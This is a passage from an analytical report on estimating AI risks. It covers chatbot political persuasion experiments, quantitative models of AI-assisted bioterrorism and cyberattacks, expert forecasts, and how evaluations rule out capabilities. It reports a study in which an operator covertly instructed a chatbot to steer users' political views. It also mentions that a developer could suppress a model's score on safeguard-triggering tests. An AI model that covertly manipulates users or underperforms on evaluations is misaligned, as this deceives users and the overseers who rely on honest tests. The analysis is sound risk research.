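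Trained people have many of the practical skills that novices lack, and may be better able to use AI's advice. Reilly and colleagues found that a one-sentence hint was enough to show that the agents had knowledge they had failed to apply. An experienced biologist could often supply that hint, and would be more likely than a novice to spot a wrong answer. Experts also gained more than students in OpenAI's 2024 trial, though not significantly. Hong and colleagues and Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited novices for their trials, so neither trial measured how much AI helps a trained biologist in the laboratory.

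## Do persuasion effects measured in experiments carry over to public opinion?

Persuasion is easier to test than dangerous biology work, for which testers have to use harmless stand-ins. A model can argue with people about a real policy, and researchers can then ask those people what they think. The measured effects are large. In one set of experiments with almost 77,000 people, a conversation of about nine minutes moved opinions by an average of 9 points on a 100-point scale.

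Those people were paid to talk about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead let people choose their own topics while a chatbot covertly argued against their view on one policy whenever it could. This had about a tenth of the effect of a single open attempt to persuade. The usual experiments therefore seem to overstate how much a chatbot can change one person's views in ordinary use. The effect on an electorate also depends on how many people the chatbot reaches, which the usual experiments don't measure.

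### Paid conversations

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used the standard design. They recruited British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked how strongly they agreed with a political statement. Participants then chatted for two to ten turns with a model instructed to change their minds, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

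OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive when it chatted with people than when they read a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of chatting remained.

Lin and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments about candidates before national elections in three countries. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that, among more than 2,300 Americans, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points (Waldron, 2026). Roughly one in ten respondents in those two countries changed how they said they would vote, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025).

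Researchers have started to measure actions as well as attitudes, because it is easier to say something than to do it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), models talked to British adults about one of eight causes and then gave them the chance to sign a real petition or donate money. The conversations had sizeable effects on what people did. But according to the study, findings about attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour. Signing a petition at the end of a chat is also much easier than voting differently weeks later.

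### What makes a model more persuasive?

Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 issues, varying the models' size, training and instructions. The gains below are in percentage points of opinion change.

| Change | Extra persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 |
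| The same method, leading developers' models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Post-training is the training a developer adds after a model has learned from large amounts of text. For the third and fourth rows, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most. This method raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Limiting access to the largest models would therefore do little to keep persuasive AI away from a campaign or a foreign government.

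The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Across all models, 81% of factual claims were accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the share was 62% when it was told to rely on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move people by 16 points on average (26 points if they had disagreed at the start) and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing. More likely, a model runs out of accurate claims when it has to make 20 or more in a short chat.

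Further increases in model size may make short written messages only slightly more persuasive. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) showed Americans a single message written by a person or by one of 24 language models. A model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 points. In a log-linear fit, each tenfold increase in size adds about 2.9 points, so a model 100 times as large as the largest in the study would move opinions by another 5.8 points. A curve that levels off fitted the data somewhat better and predicts a gain of only 1.25 points for the same increase in size.

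Another reason to prefer the flatter curve, besides its fit, is that much of the larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherent messages that stayed on topic, which the best models already did every time.

A model could still find better arguments, especially in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the top performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts.

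### From one conversation to an electorate

The effect on a whole population is a product of several quantities:

population effect = reach × willingness to engage × effect per person × persistence × share left after counter-messages

Suppose a campaign gets 2% of voters into a conversation that moves them 10 points toward its candidate, and 40% of the effect lasts until election day. If the other side does nothing, average support rises by 0.02 × 10 × 0.4, or 0.08 points. If that rise comes entirely from voters switching from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates changes by 0.16 points. That would have been enough to reverse the result in Florida in 2000, when 537 votes out of almost six million decided the presidency, but not in Georgia in 2020, where the gap was about 0.24 points.

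Even 2% may be hard to achieve. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people a dollar to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 said at least two things to the chatbot. At that rate, a campaign that showed the ad to every voter would get fewer than 1% of them into a conversation. Voters may also resent being contacted by AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a survey experiment in the US and UK, reports a penalty for campaigns that contact people this way, although participants only imagined the contact.

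Researchers know more about how long the effects last. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect in the American election experiment remained after a month. Chen and colleagues found that 57% of a chatbot's effect on attitudes to immigration remained after five weeks. In both cases, nobody was trying to change people's minds back, as an opposing campaign would. Opponents can also attack the chatbot instead of its arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's economic misconceptions if they thought it was politically biased.

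Reach could be far larger if the persuader were an assistant that people already use. If half of all voters had the same conversation with their usual chatbot, and 40% of its 10-point effect lasted, support would rise by 2 points, enough to decide many national elections. This assumes that they would all discuss politics with it. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported on voters who used AI to research their ballots or choose a candidate. But Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that, in late September 2026, elections or voting came up in only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, and people asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%.

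A small share of conversations can still involve many people. If someone has 100 conversations during a campaign, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of being about the election, they have about a 40% chance of having at least one conversation about it. The true figure is probably lower, because a few people who follow politics closely are likely to account for many of these conversations. Their views also tend to be the hardest to change.

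### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Velez and colleagues tested an assistant with a hidden instruction. They built a chatbot with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from three American states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group kept the ordinary chatbot. The second group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The third group kept the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

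| | Quiet persuasion for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a monthly payment of $1,500 | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The chatbot had few chances to persuade people. After five weeks, only a third of the quiet-persuasion group had seen the policy mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics for everyone, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the study.

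Rarity explains only part of the gap. Assignment to the quiet group raised a person's chance of meeting at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points. If those people had moved as much as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations, but the measured effect was 0.034. Rarity therefore roughly halved the effect, and something else reduced it by another factor of about five.

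The arguments themselves were probably too slight to have much effect. The sentences that named the policy had a median total of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Some of the effect may also have faded, since the researchers measured opinions immediately after the open chat but often weeks after a passing remark. The weakness of the arguments matters for forecasts because, if people start to discuss politics with assistants more often, there will be more openings for persuasion, but a brief aside will still be a weak argument.

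Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies. Their results support this for the effect per person, but the risk to democracies also depends on the other terms in the formula. If half of all voters used an assistant that moved them by one point, support would rise by half a point, six times as much as in the campaign example. The one-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on subjects where people have firmer opinions. They also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Still, a company with a hundred million users could shift public opinion without a large effect on each user.

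It would need to avoid getting caught. Participants in the quiet group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, although they did not send detectably fewer messages during the study. A less subtle attempt would be easier to notice. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and users quickly noticed.

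### What does a persuaded voter cost?

Political scientists distrusted large effects from surveys long before chatbots. In field experiments on campaigning, researchers randomly choose which voters get a visit, a call or a leaflet and which get none, and later ask both groups about the candidates. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 such experiments and found that the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Early contact sometimes changed people's minds, but the change had faded by election day. Effects were larger in some other contests, such as votes on ballot measures. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point.

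Uplift therefore depends on whether AI persuades people better than a campaign's other options. Chen and colleagues found no clear advantage for AI when they made people pay attention to both. In their first experiment, a chatbot moved attitudes to immigration by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and a three-minute video of a teacher moved them by 0.35. In a second experiment, real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds were about as persuasive as a newer model.

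Chen and colleagues then estimated that persuading one voter costs about $100 with an online video ad and $48 to $74 with a chatbot, depending on how the campaign recruits people to talk to it. The comparison is uneven in the chatbot's favor. They had asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain in real life, and they used the lowest answer, 1%, rather than the median, 14%. But they assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect.

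| Share of the survey effect that survives | Cost per vote, video ad | Cost per vote, chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for the ad, 100% for the chatbot (as published) | $100 | $48–$74 |
| 14% for the ad, 100% for the chatbot | $7 | $48–$74 |
| 14% for both | $7 | $340–$530 |

The lower rows are simple recalculations from the published figures. They show that the ranking depends almost entirely on a number that nobody has measured for chatbots. They don't show that ads are cheaper, because the field experiments give good reasons to think that 14% is too high. Scale is a firmer obstacle, because Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States. A campaign that recruited all of them would gain about 5,500 votes at the assumed persuasion rate.

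### Forecasts and election results

So far, any visible effect of AI on mass persuasion has been smaller than people feared. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its model GPT-2, partly because people might use it to write misleading news. It released the model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey at Cornell University, people had rated the credibility of the full model's text at an average of 6.9 out of 10, compared with 6.7 for a version half the size. The forecast that machines would soon write believable text was right, but people could already produce plenty of it, and propagandists still had to find readers.

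The next alarm was about fake images and voices. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) notes that the 2024 presidential election was expected to be the "first AI election", with voters facing a flood of deepfakes. Meta later reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. This is good evidence that deepfakes did not flood Meta's platforms, but it doesn't show how many people they persuaded.

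By 2026, AI content was no longer rare. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the American midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of the ads, and their party lost heavily. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won a Senate seat in Texas. Some Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*).

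The results show that AI ads don't guarantee victory, though few people thought they did. We can't tell from the results whether the ads had a small effect, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without them; Republicans might have lost by more. Most of the $187 million also went to showing the ads, which would have cost the same if a film crew had made them.

"No effect found" can therefore mean either that researchers ruled out an effect large enough to matter or that they could not have detected one. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, nearly 40 times the 0.08-point effect in the campaign example. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, researchers would need to compare random samples of about six million voters each from two electorates that were identical except for the campaign. To have the same chance of detecting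 a lasting 4-point effect among people who had the conversation, they would need only about 2,500 people in each group. Researchers can measure persuasion by randomising who gets the message, but they will rarely be able to detect it in election results.

Covert operations are harder still to assess. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a researcher who said that legitimate outlets had published some of these stories. The operation fooled some editors, but there is no public measure of whether it changed readers' minds.

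### Slow and personal influence

People who think the risk is overstated can cite nearly every result from outside surveys. Campaign contact has little effect, few people want to argue with a political chatbot, and even an assistant people had used for a month barely changed their views. Studies of personalisation also support their position. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages GPT-4 tailored to each reader were not significantly more persuasive than generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion.

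The balance of evidence suggests that knowing a few facts about a person adds little to a model's persuasiveness, although one well-known study found otherwise. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had people debate either another person or the model. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater 64% of the time, excluding ties. But none of these experiments gave a model the kind of information a long-used assistant may have, such as years of conversations about someone's health, job and marriage.

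The other gap is time. Velez and colleagues found no sign that the effect grew from week to week, which counts against small nudges adding up quickly. But eight weeks with an average of two or three mentions is a weak test of what several years with a trusted companion might do. They also changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a determined company could train the model itself to persuade. Other harms would not appear in an attitude survey. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that experts worry voters will start to doubt genuine footage as well as believe fakes.

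The sceptics have better evidence about campaigns and short-term effects. Neither side has much evidence about long-term influence by AI assistants, where the risk depends more on what a few companies decide to do than on how persuasive their models are.

Developers disagree about how to handle persuasion. OpenAI used to track it as a dangerous capability, and in 2024 rated its model o1 "medium" risk for persuasion. Chen and colleagues criticise that rating because it relied mainly on how persuasive people thought the messages were, which is a poor guide to whether the messages change anyone's mind. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and chose to address it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold that September for models that could systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

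OpenAI's approach fits the evidence that harm depends on reach as much as on skill, since investigators can look for campaigns that are finding an audience. But rules for customers don't apply to someone who runs an open model on their own computer. They also don't cover the case Velez and colleagues tested, where the company that runs the chatbot instructs it to persuade.

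## How is a test result turned into an estimate of harm?

A campaign's effect on an election depends on how many voters it reaches as well as how far it moves each one. Estimates of the harm from attacks have the same structure:

expected harm per year = number of people who try × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose 20 people a year attempt a certain crime, 1% of them succeed, and each success causes $50 million of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, even though most years pass without any damage. If AI doubled all three factors, the expected harm would rise eightfold. Capability tests mainly help estimate the chance of success.

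*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that existing studies did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. It called for analyzing the whole chain of steps behind an attack, rather than testing only models' biological knowledge. Righetti (2025) attempted such an analysis for GovAI in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*.

### Six factors behind an epidemic

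Righetti considered one scenario, in which up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, make a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. The scenario leaves out states, larger groups and other weapons, so the result is closer to a lower bound on biological risk than to a total. The model multiplies six factors, with separate values for three groups of people. "Graduates" means people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

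| Factor | Biology PhDs | Graduates | Others | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | Education and wealth statistics |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | Survey and interviews |
| Share of those who would also succeed outside it | 67% | 26% | 26% | Records of terrorism and other crime |
| Share who would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million | A few past cases and comparisons with other violence |
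| Chance that a release causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Private conversations with experts |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Natural epidemics |

There is less evidence for the estimates towards the middle of the table. To get the number of people, Righetti started from American degree statistics, estimated how many people could afford the equipment, and scaled the result up to the whole world.

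Laboratory success was harder to estimate. An earlier report had put the chance at 0% to 5% for novices, while a rough calculation from error rates in other technical work gave 0.02%. A survey in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) implied about 1% for graduates. Most of that 1% came from people who would keep trying for at least a year, and Righetti estimated that only about 8% of those who tried for a month would last that long. AI would therefore have to speed novices up a great deal to make a large difference.

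Success outside the laboratory means obtaining materials, avoiding the police and releasing the virus. In one database, 10 of 48 individuals who sought a biological weapon acquired one. Righetti argues for a higher figure, because anyone who had already succeeded in the laboratory would probably be unusually capable. He uses 50% for graduates in the text, but 26% in the detailed tables and 33% in the summary. The tables also label this factor as the share "caught or stopped", although the calculation uses it as the share who succeed. Using 50% for graduates and others would raise the estimate of risk with AI by about 70%.

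The share of people who would try is the weakest input. Public records contain about two cases in 30 years of graduates who might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could. Righetti converts this to 0.01 per million people a year. Plots to assassinate American presidents give about 0.1 per million. His figure of 0.03 lies between the two.

Multiplying the values in the table gives an annual epidemic risk of 0.16%, close to the published estimate of 0.15%. Biology PhDs account for three-quarters of the calculated risk, despite being by far the smallest group.

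### Adding AI to the model

Righetti then supposed that AI had passed two tests. In a randomised trial, it added 10 percentage points to the share of graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. In a separate exercise, it helped graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts rated satisfactory. The estimated risk rose to 1.05% a year, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

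The published values make it possible to add the changes one at a time and see how much comes from the tests:

| Change, added to those above | Annual risk of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| No help from AI | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' laboratory success doubles | 0.59% |
| Other people's laboratory success rises tenfold | 0.69% |
| Graduates and others become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

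Only the first change comes from the trial, and by itself it would roughly triple the risk. The others are Righetti's judgements about what else would be true if AI were that helpful, and they raise the increase from threefold to sevenfold. The planning exercise doesn't change any of the numbers, because he assumed that the extra people who got through the laboratory stage would be less able, and that this would offset AI's help.

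The judgements are reasonable, since leaving such effects out would amount to assuming that they are zero. But no laboratory trial could confirm them.

AI had not met the first condition by mid-2025 either. In the Active Site laboratory trial, the 95% interval for AI's effect on completing the core tasks had an upper bound of 6.9 percentage points, and those tasks were easier than the ones in Righetti's scenario.

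His death figures probably understate the expected harm that his own inputs imply. They are medians from simulations that drew each input from a range, but expected harm is a mean, which a few terrible outcomes can pull far above the median. Without AI, 90% of the simulated results lay between 146 and 35,000 deaths a year. If these results follow a log-normal distribution, their mean is about four times the median, or 8,000 deaths a year.

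### How far did the reviewers differ?

Six experts and five superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) reviewed a draft and gave their own values for every input. Their median estimate was that AI would raise the annual risk from 0.1% to 0.6%, while Righetti estimated a rise from 0.15% to 1.05%. The experts alone estimated a rise from 0.2% to 0.6%. They thought that about 350,000 people could make a virus with AI's help, compared with Righetti's estimate of 981,000.

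This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the reviewers had read his reasoning and numbers before giving their own estimates. The reviewers also disagreed widely, which the medians do not show. For some inputs, one reviewer's 90% range did not overlap with another's. Four reviewers thought people with technical degrees were less likely to become terrorists, and two thought the opposite. One reviewer said the success rates inside and outside the laboratory were too intertwined to estimate separately.

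Uncertainty also grew with every multiplication. The reviewers' typical range covered a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the risk of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths.

### A model of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to spying by states. It calculates the expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The values for a world without useful AI come from crime data, security companies' reports and case studies.

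The nine risk models represented AI's ability by its scores on two benchmarks, one of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles and one of 40 real vulnerabilities. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) had pointed out that no cybersecurity benchmark linked its scores to concrete threats. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper to the nine models, concludes that converting capability directly into risk is not feasible because the links between them are too complex.

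Murray and colleagues therefore asked experts to convert test results into estimates of harm. They told each expert the hardest task that an imaginary AI could solve, then asked for estimates such as how many criminals would attack small companies with ransomware. Nine of the 43 experts they approached agreed to take part. These experts covered only one scenario, because it required 50 estimates from each of them in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts.

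In the scenario that both groups covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the real experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the real experts' figure for the increase in harm could be more than ten times the simulated experts' figure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, records concern that simulated experts have not been validated, but also strong interest in testing them because human experts are scarce and expensive.

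The AI of late 2025 raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it for ransomware against large companies and spying by states. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But part of the decrease was a statistical artefact. Some of the original estimates had a long upper tail, and the simulated experts replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. Removing the tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

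The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can write a deceptive email, so this result comes almost entirely from the simulated experts' general view of AI.

The two models rely on judgement in different places:

| Input | Epidemic model | Cyberattack model |
|---|---|---|
| Who could attack | Population statistics | Crime data and reports |
| How often they try | Judgement from a few cases | Crime data and reports |
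| AI's effect on attempts | Judgement | Judgement, given a benchmark score |
| AI's effect on success | Trial for graduates, judgement for the rest | Judgement, given a benchmark score |
| Harm per success | Natural epidemics | Past losses, with judgement of AI's effect |

The cyberattack model uses test results more widely, but it always relies on someone's judgment of what a score means. Its advantage is that cyberattacks are common, so researchers can check within a few years whether a forecast that ransomware will double was right. However, victims often keep attacks quiet, and public data rarely include failed ones.

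Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assumed that every attacker had full access to AI without safeguards, and they did not model how defenders would adapt. Both choices raise the estimates, while the simulated experts' caution may lower them.

### A threshold that AI had already crossed

An analyst can also skip the factors and ask experts for the final probability, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in the survey by Williams and colleagues. The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then revised their estimates under 13 hypothetical advances in AI.

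The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the set of practical laboratory questions. Most respondents did not expect AI to do this until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio later tested this and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025. AI had probably also passed another of the survey's hypothetical tests, which used long written questions about biological threats.

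On the simplest reading, the experts' own forecasts now implied a risk of 1.5%, but there are good reasons to doubt that reading. When the experts imagined AI passing the test years earlier than they expected, they may also have imagined much faster progress on everything else, including practical help in the laboratory. They would then have seen the test score more as a sign of danger than as a cause of it.

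Another answer from the same survey supports this explanation. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, compared with 1.5% if AI scored highly on a set of questions. The difference is too small to mean much, but the first development would be far more alarming than the second. The answers therefore suggest that the experts were not distinguishing finely between a test score and a practical ability.

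Their estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

### Forecasting the laboratory trial

The Active Site trial allowed forecasts to be checked against its results. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict, before the results were known, how many novices in each group would finish the core tasks.

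| | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents (median) | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The median respondent overestimated the AI group's success rate fivefold. The virologists' estimates were furthest from the result, mainly because they expected so many novices to succeed without AI. The ratio between their two medians was the smallest in the table. With so few people in each group of respondents, the differences between their estimates could be due to chance.

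The trial only partly contradicted these forecasts. All three differences in the table are above the trial's 95% interval for the difference, but all three ratios are within its interval for the ratio. The respondents were clearly wrong about how many novices would finish, but they may have been less wrong about how much AI multiplies a novice's chances.

Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. AI had already passed the virology threshold when the survey was done. If these respondents had reacted as the experts in the earlier survey said they would, the median should have been much nearer 1.5%. The two surveys had different respondents and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, but the comparison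 is further evidence against treating 1.5% as a current estimate.

Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change was modest for people who had expected AI to help much more than it did in the trial, but it was sensible given how little the trial could rule out. They may also have been thinking of risks from accidents, states and trained scientists, and a trial with novices provides little evidence about those.

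For the same reason, a large effect in a future trial would raise the forecasters' estimates only to a limited extent. If a repeat found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold difference, the median estimate of the risk would roughly double, from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters did not expect such a large effect soon. They predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

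Forecasters have made large errors in both directions. They expected AI to take years longer than it did to match top virologists on a test, but expected too much of the same generation of models in the laboratory. A panel's record of predicting test scores is a poor guide to how well it will predict what people can do with AI, and an even poorer guide to how well it will predict deaths.

### What would a quiet decade show?

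Waiting is a poor way to check an estimate of annual risk, because a decade without an epidemic of this kind is likely whether the risk is 0.3% or 1.5% a year. The chance of such a decade is 0.997^10, or 97%, at the lower risk and 0.985^10, or 86%, at the higher one. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally plausible should end the decade only 53% confident in the lower one.

It would take about 200 years without an incident to rule out a constant annual risk of 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. The risk will not stay constant that long, because the models, their users and the safeguards will change.

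An epidemic would be much stronger evidence. The chance of at least one epidemic in ten years is 3% at the lower risk and 14% at the higher, so seeing one would make the same person 83% confident in the higher estimate. But it would not show whether AI had helped cause the epidemic, and it would come too late for the estimate to serve its purpose.

Failed attempts should be far more common than epidemics, so counting them is a quicker check on the estimate. If Righetti's rates apply to everyone in his three groups, including people who could never succeed, they imply two or three serious attempts a year worldwide. Among graduates alone, they imply about 18 in 30 years, but public records contain only about two. Either the rates are too high or most attempts never become public. Some experts told him that the true number of people in the United States who set out to use the poison ricin is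 more than 30 times the public count. Outside researchers don't know which explanation is right for epidemic weapons, though intelligence agencies may.

### Are the numbers worse than no numbers?

The estimate of 0.15% a year depends on private conversations and a guess about how many people want to start an epidemic, though it looks like a measurement. Righetti himself notes that analysts have reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism from similar models. Readers who remember only the number will be more confident in it than anyone who worked on it. A company that wants to release an AI model could also choose inputs that keep the estimate below its risk limit.

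The usual reply is that decisions imply an estimate anyway. Righetti's model puts the added harm at about $100 billion a year if AI passes both of his tests, with each death valued at roughly $8.75 million. If a safeguard that would remove all of this harm costs $1 billion a year, a government that accepts his other inputs but refuses to pay for it is acting as if the added risk of an epidemic is below about 1 in 10,000 a year, without having to defend that estimate.

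This reply is right that refusing to calculate does not avoid the problem, but a poor estimate is still too imprecise for some decisions. Righetti's range for the added harm runs from $10 billion to $1 trillion a year. A safeguard costing $1 billion would be worth buying anywhere in that range. One that cost $50 billion, or lost medical research worth that much, would be well worth it if the harm were $1 trillion but not if it were $10 billion. Quoting only the $100 billion figure would hide this difference.

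The range also covers only uncertainty about the inputs, not the possibility that the model has the wrong structure, for example because one person's success inspires others to try or because governments clamp down after the first serious attempt.

Published numbers make it easier to find the source of a disagreement. One person may call the risk "low" and another "serious" when both have the same probability in mind. If they each put numbers on the six factors, they may find that they agree about the laboratory results but differ a hundredfold on how many people would try to cause harm. Another laboratory trial would not settle that disagreement.

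## How should tests be designed and used when the extrapolation is uncertain?

Every estimate of harm combines several kinds of evidence, because no single method can supply all of it. The main methods support different claims:

| Method | Claim it supports best | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | One model does better than another on these tasks | Whether people can use the skill outside the test |
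| Controlled trial with people | AI changed these people's success at this task by this much | Other people, other tasks and later models |
| Open-world evaluation | An AI agent can do this real task | How often it would succeed |
| Monitoring of real use | Some people are trying to misuse this model in these ways | Misuse that nobody detects, and use of models that nobody monitors |

Cost largely determines which method people use. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, and that a large enough laboratory trial costs millions. Running an existing benchmark on a new model costs much less, whereas a trial needs new participants each time. SecureBio expects that researchers might repeat such trials once a year, far less often than companies release models.

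### When does a failed test rule out a danger?

SecureBio argues that cheap tests are most useful for ruling capabilities out. If testers try hard to get a model's best performance and the model still lacks knowledge that an attack requires, it probably can't help much with that attack.

The strength of this argument depends on how often a dangerous model would fail the test. Suppose analysts think a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Suppose also that a harmless model would fail the test 90% of the time and a dangerous one 5% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to 1.4%. But if the testers put in so little effort that a dangerous model would fail half the time, the chance drops only to 12%.

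A model's failure on a test is also weak evidence of safety if an attacker doesn't need the skill it measures. A trained biologist may already have the knowledge that the model lacks, or there may be another way to reach the same goal. SecureBio adds that a developer could deliberately suppress a model's score on a test that triggers expensive safeguards. Small gains in skill can also matter a lot, as when coding agents suddenly became popular once they were good enough for everyday work. A model just below such a threshold would look reassuring, but its successor might cross it.

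Tests can rule out a dangerous capability only while models still fail them. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, which Kapoor and colleagues quote, Anthropic writes that the model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". Once a model passes, testers need a harder benchmark or a different kind of evidence.

### Open-world evaluations

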